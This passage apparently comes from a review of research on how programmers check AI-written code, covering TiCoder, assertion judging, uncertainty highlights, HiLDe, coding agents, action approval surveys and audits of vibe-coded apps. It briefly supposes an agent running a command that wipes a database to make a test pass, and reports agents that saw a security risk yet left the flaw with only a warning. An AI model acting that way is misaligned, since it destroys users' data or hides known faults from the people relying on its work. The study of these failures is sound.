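The display could reveal this fault only because the supplied input contained a tie. Without a tie, the values shown beside a faulty program could have looked as reasonable as those beside a correct program.

### Confirming examples

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research and two universities that asks the user about particular inputs before showing any code. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user a test, asks whether the result is right, and discards the programs whose results conflict with the answer.

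One of their tasks was a function that returns true if a string consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by a single underscore, and false otherwise. Suppose the model writes three programs, of which only C is correct:

| Input | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa_bb | true | true | true |
| aa_bb_cc | true | true | false |
| Aa_bb | true | false | false |

TiCoder chooses the test that splits the programs most evenly, because either answer then removes many of them. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one. The first input scores 0/3 = 0, since all three programs agree and the user's answer would not help choose between them. The other two inputs each score 1/2. If TiCoder asks whether "aa_bb_cc" should return true and the user says no, it removes A and B and keeps C.

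If the user says yes by mistake, TiCoder keeps A and B and discards C. Having the model write a hundred programs would not help, because every correct program returns false for this input, so TiCoder would discard it. A correct answer to the next question, about "Aa_bb", then leaves only B, which is faulty. The user also receives the mistaken example as an approved test, which B passes but a corrected version of B would fail.

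Fakhoury and colleagues tested whether people benefit in practice with 15 programmers from industry and universities. Each did three tasks with three different assistants and had up to 15 minutes per task. One assistant showed only five programs. Another first showed two tests with their outputs and asked whether each should pass. The third showed only the tests' inputs and asked the participant to supply the outputs. GPT-3.5 had written the tests and the faulty programs, and the researchers had added one correct program to each set. Participants had to say which program, if any, was correct. They could run the programs but not change them.

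| | Programs only | Judge the output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correctness | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mean workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Mean time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Only the 0.84 success rate, from the version of TiCoder that had programmers judge outputs, differs significantly from the 0.40 without TiCoder (p = 0.001). Workload was significantly lower with both versions of TiCoder, and time did not differ significantly. The design called for 15 attempts with each assistant, but the published averages fit 13 attempts at judging outputs and 17 at supplying them. The successes were then probably 6 of 15 without TiCoder, 11 of 13 for judging outputs and 11 of 17 for supplying them. A simple test of the first two counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is weaker evidence than the published figure. The published figure comes from a model that allows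 for differences between people and tasks.

Part of the gain comes from having fewer programs to choose from. People who answered the questions correctly saw three or four programs instead of five, which raises the success rate of guessing from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That increase is too small to explain a rise from 40% to 84%, so the examples probably also helped people judge the remaining programs. However, the original set always included a correct program, so the trial didn't test how often TiCoder's users would approve a faulty program when the model had written no correct one, as in the letter-pair task.

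Supplying an output was harder than judging one. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the output 0 confirmed it, but half of those who had to fill in the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. They recommend letting users skip a question, since an unanswered question removes no programs.

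The researchers also simulated a user who never makes a mistake, whose answers came from a reference solution. On 427 short Python puzzles, the share of GPT-4-32k's first suggestions that passed the hidden tests rose from 67% to 82% after this user answered one yes-or-no question. Real users would gain less, because they sometimes answer wrongly.

### Judging general rules

An example covers only one input, so some researchers propose asking programmers to approve an assertion instead. An assertion is a line of code that states a rule for every input and raises an error if the program breaks it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell good assertions from bad ones. They showed 86 Python programmers ten assertions each, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for a set of functions, and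 told them to assume the functions were correct.

One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. A faulty assertion for it was:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1. The assertion requires both 1s from the first list, so it raises an error.

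Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing at random. They therefore approved 51% of the incorrect ones. At these rates, if half of all assertions were incorrect, about 41% of the approved ones would be too. Participants were about equally confident in both kinds of verdict, with average ratings of around 4 out of 5.

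Comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and they raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. Similarly, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that earlier research on decision aids found that explanations can make people rely on an AI whether or not it is right.

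TiCoder's participants made fewer mistakes when judging concrete examples, though they saw only a few and the tasks were different. A programmer can work out an example by hand, but to reject a faulty rule they have to think of an input that breaks it, which is similar to finding the fault in the original program.

### Highlighting uncertain code

A coding assistant could mark the code most likely to be wrong, much as a spellchecker underlines doubtful words. One possible signal is the probability that the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes code. But a low probability does not always indicate an error. When the model names a new variable, many names would work, so each has a low probability. A common mistake can also have a high probability because it occurs often in the training data.

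Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared the model's token probabilities with a prediction of which tokens a programmer would change. They made the prediction by having six programmers correct each of the study's faulty Codex programs and marking the tokens that at least four of them edited. The test favoured these edit-based highlights, since they came from people who had already corrected the same programs. Thirty employees of a large technology company then did three tasks, one without highlights, one with highlights based on the model's probabilities and one with highlights based on likely edits. The two methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

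| | No highlights | Model's probabilities | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time in minutes (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers worked faster when likely edits were highlighted than when the highlights marked tokens to which the model assigned low probability, but the improvement over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed were not significant, and the time limit affected them. About 70% of attempts ran out of time when programmers had no highlights or had low-probability tokens highlighted, compared with 44% when likely edits were highlighted.

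Participants followed the useful highlights. They left 35% of the tokens highlighted as likely edits unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlighting. For tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability, they left 74% unchanged with highlighting and 77% without, so highlighting these tokens made almost no difference.

A rough calculation from the published averages gives no sign that highlights did harm by making unmarked code seem safe. People left about 87% of the tokens outside the likely edits unchanged, whether or not the likely edits were highlighted.

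Participants could see and run the unit tests, so these scores do not come from hidden tests. The tests did not cover one fault in a task to convert a number to base 7. Codex's program added an extra zero, and deleting it was enough to pass every test, but the program would still fail on one unusual input. Three of nine people with likely edits highlighted submitted that version, as did three of ten with highlights based on the model's probabilities and two of eleven without highlights. Those with likely edits highlighted submitted it after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 for those without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the highlights, but they leave the question open because the groups were so small.

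### Showing alternatives

Participants in that trial complained that a highlight did not tell them what to change. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, HiLDe, that also shows alternatives. For each of the model's other candidate tokens, HiLDe writes out how the line would continue. A second model explains how each alternative differs and rates how much the difference matters. HiLDe then highlights the few places where the first model was uncertain and the choice matters. If the assistant hashes a password with a fast function, for example, the user can open a list of alternatives and pick a slower, safer function.

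Eighteen people, mostly graduate students, did two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary completion tool. Both tools used the same open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The ordinary tool also offered up to five versions of each suggestion, but without highlights or explanations. The model tended to write vulnerable code on these tasks, two of which were in Python and two in C. The researchers asked for code that participants would feel comfortable publishing, but didn't mention security. Two researchers independently counted the vulnerabilities using a prepared list, then agreed on the totals.

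| | HiLDe | Ordinary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean vulnerabilities per person (two tasks) | 2.67 | 3.89 |
| Deliberate security repairs, all participants | 30 | 12 |
| Mean time before accepting a suggestion | 76 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Mean time per task | 515 seconds | 396 seconds |
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The total number of vulnerabilities was 48 instead of 70, a significant fall (p = 0.01). The 18 extra repairs could account for most of the difference, which suggests that participants had not simply received better code. Every password solution written with the ordinary tool used insecure hashing, because that tool offered only an unsalted fast hash. Some participants took repetition across suggestions as a sign of quality, and one thought a repeated pattern was "standard procedure".

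Participants took twice as long to accept a suggestion with HiLDe as with the comparison tool, and reported about the same workload with both. A tool can therefore reduce misplaced acceptance without making checking quicker or easier. Showing a safer option next to the suggested one gives people a reason to stop, and makes them more likely to find a fault when they do. One participant said the options had motivated them to choose something more secure, although they did not usually think about security.

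The trial does not show how much of this came from the alternatives themselves, because the researchers had also adjusted the second model's instructions slightly to bring out security-related choices. The ordinary tool did not have this adjustment. A comparison tool that gave security warnings without alternatives would have separated the two effects.

Participants' confidence hardly changed, so the gap between their confidence and their performance narrowed only because their code improved. They still left 2.67 vulnerabilities on average and rated their confidence at 4.4 out of 5. Anaya González and colleagues report significantly higher trust in AI code with HiLDe, but their figures show lower trust (3.39 against 3.72), so either the claim or the figures must be wrong.

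### Generated tests and AI reviewers

Programmers can also ask a model to write the tests, but those tests may be wrong too. *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman, 2025) describes a student who found an error in a test ChatGPT wrote for a function that was supposed to return the first letter of each word. The test expected "HW" from "HelloWorld", but that is a single word, so the right answer is "H". The student corrected the test by hand; otherwise, a correct program would have failed it.

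Researchers can score a set of tests by making many small changes to a working program and counting how many of the altered versions the tests catch. Ardic and colleagues used this measure, called the mutation score, with 12 students who had the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. The score did not differ significantly depending on whether the ideas and the code for the tests came from the student or from ChatGPT. With so few students, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

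Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, tried an assistant that points out untested behaviour but leaves students to write the tests. They compared eight students who used it with ten who used a general AI assistant. Most measures of test quality were similar, and in one task the eight students covered a similar share of the requirements with fewer tests. The groups were not fully random, because one student switched to a general assistant and the researchers moved that student to the general-assistant group. Both studies measured test quality, but not whether better tests led anyone to reject a faulty program.

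Research on AI reviewers has a similar gap. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often reject correct code and also pass faulty code, sometimes with explanations that do not justify the verdict. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), even the combined findings of several reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. Neither paper tested how programmers would act on the models' reviews. Trials with people often measure speed instead. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average review by 23%. Reviewers may have found the same problems faster or looked less carefully, and determining which would require a list of known faults in the code.

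### Why ordinary examples miss security flaws

Flaws that appear only on unusual inputs limit each kind of tool. For example, the insecure "/safedir" function from the Stanford experiment gave the right result on every ordinary path.

Live values would show the path "/safedir/link" passing the check and the file opening, just as they would for a harmless file. The user would have to know that the link leads outside the folder to see a problem. Live values can reveal some other flaws, such as a password stored in plain text. But an unsalted hash looks like any other random string, unless the user registers two people with the same password and notices that the hashes match.

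TiCoder prioritizes inputs on which its candidate programs disagree. If every candidate checks only how the path begins, they will agree on every path, and the flaw will not affect which question TiCoder asks. If one candidate does follow links, TiCoder might ask whether "/safedir/link" should open. The file appears to be inside the permitted folder, so the user would probably say yes, and TiCoder would then discard the secure program.

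Highlights that mark low-probability code can miss a popular but insecure method, because the model may assign it a high probability. Highlights based on likely edits depend on what earlier programmers changed, so they can miss flaws that those programmers overlooked.

HiLDe's trial included a version of this task. Participants often chose an alternative that removes the two dots from a path, but none chose the one that follows links. Only one participant reportedly guarded against both dots and links, and that participant was using the ordinary tool and had looked up the documentation.

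In the formula, *d* is close to zero for these flaws, and a check that can't reveal a flaw is not worth making, however little effort it takes. Raising *d* requires knowledge of the attack, from documentation, an expert, or a model prompted specifically to look for security problems. When prompted this way, Copilot added the missing name check in fewer than half of the replayed conversations about the Java connection task. CriticGPT identified the links in a "/safedir" function, but its proposed fix still followed them.

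A tool could also include that knowledge in the example. It could ask whether the function should open "/safedir/link" and explain that this path points to the system's list of user accounts. Even a programmer who had never heard of symbolic links would probably say no. None of these trials tested such questions.

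## Coding agents in the laboratory and in released software

A programmer who works with a coding agent has to approve both its code and its actions. The code usually arrives as a diff, a list of the lines the agent added and removed. The agent may also ask for permission before it runs a command, installs a package or reads a private file, and the programmer then has to judge the effect before it happens.

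A diff doesn't show everything an agent did. Suppose an agent is fixing a failing test in a web application built with Django, a Python framework, and asks to run this command:

```
python manage.py flush --no-input
```

Suppose a coding agent proposes a command that deletes all the data in the database. If the programmer approves it, the test may pass afterwards, and the diff may contain a single sensible line. Neither a careful review nor a hidden test suite run on the finished code will find anything wrong with that line. To score the programmer's decision about the command, researchers would need a log of every action and a key identifying the harmful ones. None of the studies below has such a key. Their researchers scored code, watched people work or asked them about their habits.

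### Students with an agent or a restricted chatbot

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a small web game. The game resembled noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, except that each player placed two symbols per turn and had to fill a whole row or column to win. The researchers randomly gave half the students an agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject its changes. The other half had a chatbot that had no access to their code, refused to write the game and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. Both assistants ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

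The chatbot group is an unusual control because its students had to write the code or adapt snippets by hand, whereas an ordinary chat assistant would have written the whole game on request. The experiment therefore shows what changes when people stop writing code themselves, but provides little evidence about how agents compare with ordinary chat assistants.

Students saw the requirements but not the 15-rule rubric used to score their programs. One rule was that players could not place a symbol on an occupied square, and none of the rules concerned security. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, marked the programs, and on 20 of them its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with one researcher's (kappa 0.96).

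The agent group met more of the rules and finished sooner. Each student then answered up to 12 questions that another model had written about their code. Students could see only the snippet each question was about, and the researchers had not told them that there would be questions.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Pick your own code from two equivalent versions | 59% | 96% |
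| State the purpose of a piece of your code | 63% | 86% |
| Predict the effect of changing your code | 74% | 75% |

A simple average of the four rows is about 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group. The largest gap is in recognising their own code, where the agent group did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. But the two versions did the same thing, so a student could understand the program well without remembering which one it used. The gap in knowing what a function is for is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know that can't tell whether the function does what it should.

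The last type of question is closest to reviewing a diff, since a reviewer has to work out what a change will do. The groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that students with the agent understood how the website behaved without knowing its code. There is therefore good evidence that agents harm people's knowledge of what a program contains and what its parts are for, but not that they harm the ability to predict what a change will do.

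Students with the chatbot finished less of the game, which might have led to easier questions. The gap in comprehension remained after the researchers adjusted for the initial score, and they found no clear difference in difficulty between the two groups' questions.

### Extending the game without the agent

All students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had the restricted chatbot, and the researchers scored the work with a second rubric of 12 rules. The agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher after the researchers adjusted for results on a web programming quiz. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the experiment could have missed a large difference in either direction.

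Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from better code raised the agent group's score by about 18 points and weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The second estimate may be too large because the researchers could not assign comprehension at random. A student with skills that the quiz missed would tend to do well on both the questions and the new features, even if comprehension did not cause the better features.

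The researchers also looked at how students handled the agent's changes. Sending another request without responding to the pending changes accepted them automatically. A student could handle changes differently at different times, so the rows below overlap.

| Way of handling changes | Students | Comprehension | Background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Rejected or edited by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
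| Clicked "Accept All" | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Students who accepted changes automatically had the weakest comprehension, and the link remained after adjustment for the quiz. However, the two extreme rows contain only six and seven students, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. It also can't show whether students understood less because they did not look at the changes, or did not look because they would have understood little. Even those who accepted changes file by file understood their code less well than the average student with the chatbot.

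How students worded their requests was similarly linked to comprehension. Students who translated a requirement into technical terms averaged 74%, compared with 65% for those who pasted it in. But 25 of the 27 students with the agent pasted in a requirement at least once, so the 65% is close to the whole group's average.

### High scores and the ability to spot faults

In the chatbot group, students who did better on the background quiz also wrote better games. In the agent group, the agent met most of the requirements for the students, and nearly everyone scored highly on the initial task, whatever their background. But the less experienced students in that group understood their code less well.

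Such a score is a poor measure of how well the user checks code because, as in the earlier example of the judge, a better assistant reduces the number of faulty programs even if people check no better. With an agent that is wrong 40% of the time, a user who repairs every fault scores 100% and one who catches none scores 60%. If the agent is wrong only 5% of the time, the user who catches none scores 95%. As agents improve, a careless user's score on hidden tests approaches an expert's, and researchers need many more programs to tell them apart.

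Dissanayake and colleagues avoided this problem by planting faults. Balepur and colleagues planted none, so nobody knows how many of their students would have noticed if the agent's game had let players overwrite each other's symbols.

The students were partly aware of what they didn't understand. Those who said they understood their code tended to score higher on the questions, and the agent group reported weaker understanding than the chatbot group. They still preferred the agent, and one remarked, "I didn't have to think at all." The questionnaire also asked students to tick the requirements they believed their program met. The researchers do not report comparing these answers with the rubric, which would have measured overconfidence directly.

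### Fourteen engineers at work

Professional engineers also rarely raised security with an agent. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers with one to five years of experience, then watched 14 of them program with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose to add a feature, start a project or fix a bug, and one did all three. The tasks did not mention security, although the interviews just before had been almost entirely about it.

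None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request. (One passage in the paper puts the number at 12, which is also the number who never caught a security problem.) Two engineers caught a problem that the task had not mentioned. One of them, P10, was building a service that updates users' profiles. There are two ways for such a service to decide whose profile to change:

```python
# Unsafe: the sender names the user
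user_id = request.json["user_id"]

# Safer: the server looks up who is logged in
user_id = session["user_id"]
```

The agent had written something like the first version, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's user ID. P10 saw this immediately. The task description had said that the request would contain a user ID, so the agent was following the specification, and an engineer had to notice that the specification itself was unsafe. The other engineer, P12, finished a repair and asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent mentioned attacks that overload a server with requests, which he had not considered.

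Two out of 14 is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 43%. Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience did not reliably predict who caught a problem, but with only two successes they had little chance of detecting such a link. They reviewed screen recordings and the finished code, but do not describe a fixed list of vulnerabilities like those in the earlier audits.

The engineers' everyday habits are known only from interviews, in which they described reading AI code before running it, approving changes one at a time and removing an agent's permission to write files. Most rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10. They may be more careful at work than they were in the sessions, because mistakes matter more there. One engineer was satisfied with his result in the study but said he would not be in his job.

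Bappy and colleagues argue that AI assistants lead programmers to think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. They did not observe anyone working without AI, so their sessions can't show such a change. In the Bonn password studies, students worked without AI assistants, and most of those who received no security instruction ignored security.

### Approving an agent's actions

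The best evidence on how people approve actions is also self-reported. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked how carefully users reviewed an agent's code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review.

| | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
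|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Other respondents | 65 of 97 (67%) |

Many people who say they review code carefully also say they approve an agent's actions with little or no checking. Careful reviewers and other users differ on this by 6 percentage points (95% interval −7 to 19), so careful reviewers may still be somewhat more careful about actions.

The 61% is high partly because it counts anyone who often approved at least one of seven types of action. For a single type, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other outside services. Approving a familiar command without studying it can be reasonable. The survey did not ask which actions people had approved or whether any had caused harm.

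People who inspected diffs reported looking more closely at four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve many actions may see more go wrong, so the gap does not show that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

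People who gave agents more freedom also looked less closely at the actions the agents still asked about. When people stepped in, 65% said it was because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. About 63% required an approval or a warning before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Without a record, a mistaken approval is hard to detect later.

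Half the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This differs from overconfidence, because someone may accept such code while knowing it could be faulty. Such a person would learn little from a warning about AI errors.

### Vulnerabilities in released software

Audits of released software avoid the artificial setting of a laboratory. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied vibe coding, in which a person describes an application in ordinary language and an agent does nearly all the programming. They searched GitHub for traces of the agents Claude Code and Lovable. They kept 9,041 applications that an AI had started and in which AI had made at least 90% of the changes and written at least 90% of the lines. They then audited 200 applications chosen at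 random from the 984 web applications that were live on the internet.

AI auditors examined each application four times and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers used AI to merge duplicates and discard reports that did not lead to a workable attack. Two researchers then independently checked the remaining 1,287 reports (kappa 0.87) and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and about two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. The most common type, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, where the program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or change something, as in the profile service that P10 corrected.

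The obvious test would miss some of these flaws. In one application, a note in the login page's code said that a password check still had to be added, followed by "For now, just log them in." An owner who typed the right password would get in and see nothing wrong, but anyone else could get in with the owner's email address and any password. Even a beginner would have found the flaw by reading the code. Deng and colleagues traced 50 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities to unfinished work of this kind and more than half to security requirements that nobody had stated, such as checking permissions on the server.

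The 91% figure shows that vibe-coded applications are often unsafe. The audit didn't examine similar applications written by people, so it doesn't show that vibe-coded applications are less safe than human-written ones.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 37,623 pull requests from agents and people. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or refuse. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027 in projects that had also received pull requests from agents. All date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from public projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

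Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for security smells, pieces of text that often indicate a vulnerability, such as a password written into the code. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Much of the difference came from passwords and other credentials, which appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones.

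The rate differed widely between agents, at 1.6% for Cursor and 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were also about eight times the usual size. Maintainers later reversed 6.1% of the merged changes from OpenAI's Codex agent (a newer product than the Codex model in the Stanford experiment), 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from an agent called Devin. The tasks were not randomly assigned, so people may have given agents the easier ones. A "human" pull request may also contain code from an assistant that left no trace.

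Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, asked 162 vibe coders how they check their code. A third were professional developers, a third were novices and a third had no programming background. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never did had no programming background. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality. Of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could match with ones given about four weeks earlier, 25 had described their experience differently the first time, so the groups are approximate. Respondents may also have meant different things by "checking", from reading every line to opening the application once.

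### Why the results are compatible

Finding vulnerabilities in 91% of applications and smells in 2.9% of agents' pull requests may look contradictory, but an application is far larger than a pull request. If vulnerabilities occur at random at a rate of *d* per 1,000 lines, the share of programs with at least one is

1 − e^(−*dn*),

where *n* is the program's length in thousands of lines. Deng and colleagues found 0.41 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. At that rate:

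| Length | Share with at least one vulnerability |
|---|---|
| 60 lines, a typical pull request from Codex or Devin | 2% |
| 150 lines, the average number that Kraishan searched | 6% |
| 8,000 lines, a typical vibe-coded application | 96% |

The same rate of mistakes could therefore produce percentages as far apart as those in the two studies. The calculation is only an illustration, because the studies counted different things. Kraishan searched for suspicious text, so the search did not cover the most common type of vulnerability in the audit, a missing permission check, which leaves no text to find. Some of the smells may be harmless, while the auditors confirmed that every vulnerability they counted was exploitable.

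The software also came from different kinds of projects. Established projects usually already have working login and permission code, and maintainers who can reject an agent's changes. A vibe coder starts with nothing, so the agent has to write the login and permission code correctly. Deng and colleagues also included only projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, which excluded those where people had rewritten much of the agent's work. That was sensible for a study of vibe coding, but the audit can't show how secure agents' code is after thorough human revision.

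None of these studies can show how often users are overconfident, either. The auditors had the programs but did not ask the owners about them, so an owner may have believed the application was secure, known it was not, or never thought about it. A merged pull request shows that a maintainer accepted it, but not how confident the maintainer was in its security. Kraishan had review records for between 5% (Codex) and 51% (Copilot) of each agent's pull requests, so in most cases the data don't show whether anyone read the code. Wu et al. and Fawzy et al. asked people about their habits and opinions but inspected none of their programs.

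A future audit could fill this gap by questioning owners before testing their software. For example, researchers could ask each owner whether one logged-in customer can read another customer's records, and how sure the owner is. They could then try it with two test accounts and compare the result with the owner's answer.

### Older models in the experiments

The students and engineers whom researchers watched or scored used models that were already old by late 2026. The students' agent ran on a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the engineers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025. Balepur and colleagues had access to newer models, and used GPT-5.2 to write their questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the programs. The latest pull requests are from July 2025. Respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues described their use of agents in the summer of 2026, but nobody scored their work.

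A newer agent would probably build the students' game with fewer faults, and the hidden score would reveal even less about the students. Its effect on comprehension is harder to predict, because it might write clearer code and better explanations or make larger changes that fewer people read. An agent that works for longer on its own may also take more actions, which would make careless approvals more harmful.

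Deng and colleagues tested newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, but without users. They took 70 vulnerabilities from their audit, restored each project to its state before the mistake and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight conditions, and counted how often the vulnerability came back. Seven of the conditions were:

| Condition | Vulnerability came back |
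|---|---|
| Middle model (Terra), short request | 26% |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 40% |
| Stronger model (Sol) | 26% |
| Request to review its own changes | 24% |
| Request for code "ready for production" | 11% |
| Added set of security instructions | 12% |
| Detailed technical request | 46% |

These are all places where an earlier agent had gone wrong, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary work. Newer models still make some of the same mistakes, and the strongest of the three did no better than the middle one. Asking the agent to review its changes, without mentioning security, barely helped.

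Balepur and colleagues propose that agents could encourage users to rewrite requests in technical terms, because students who used such terms understood their code best. In the newer trial, however, detailed technical requests brought the vulnerability back far more often than short ones, apparently because the agent followed them more literally. So although technical requests go with better understanding, they may also lead to less secure code, particularly when the user's instructions contain the mistake.

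In 90 of the 434 runs in which a vulnerability came back, the agent had recognised the risk but left the flaw in place. It often added a warning, comment or recommendation instead. A user who read the warning could have asked for a repair, while one who accepted the changes automatically would have released the flaw. The trial had no users, so it can't show how many would have done each.
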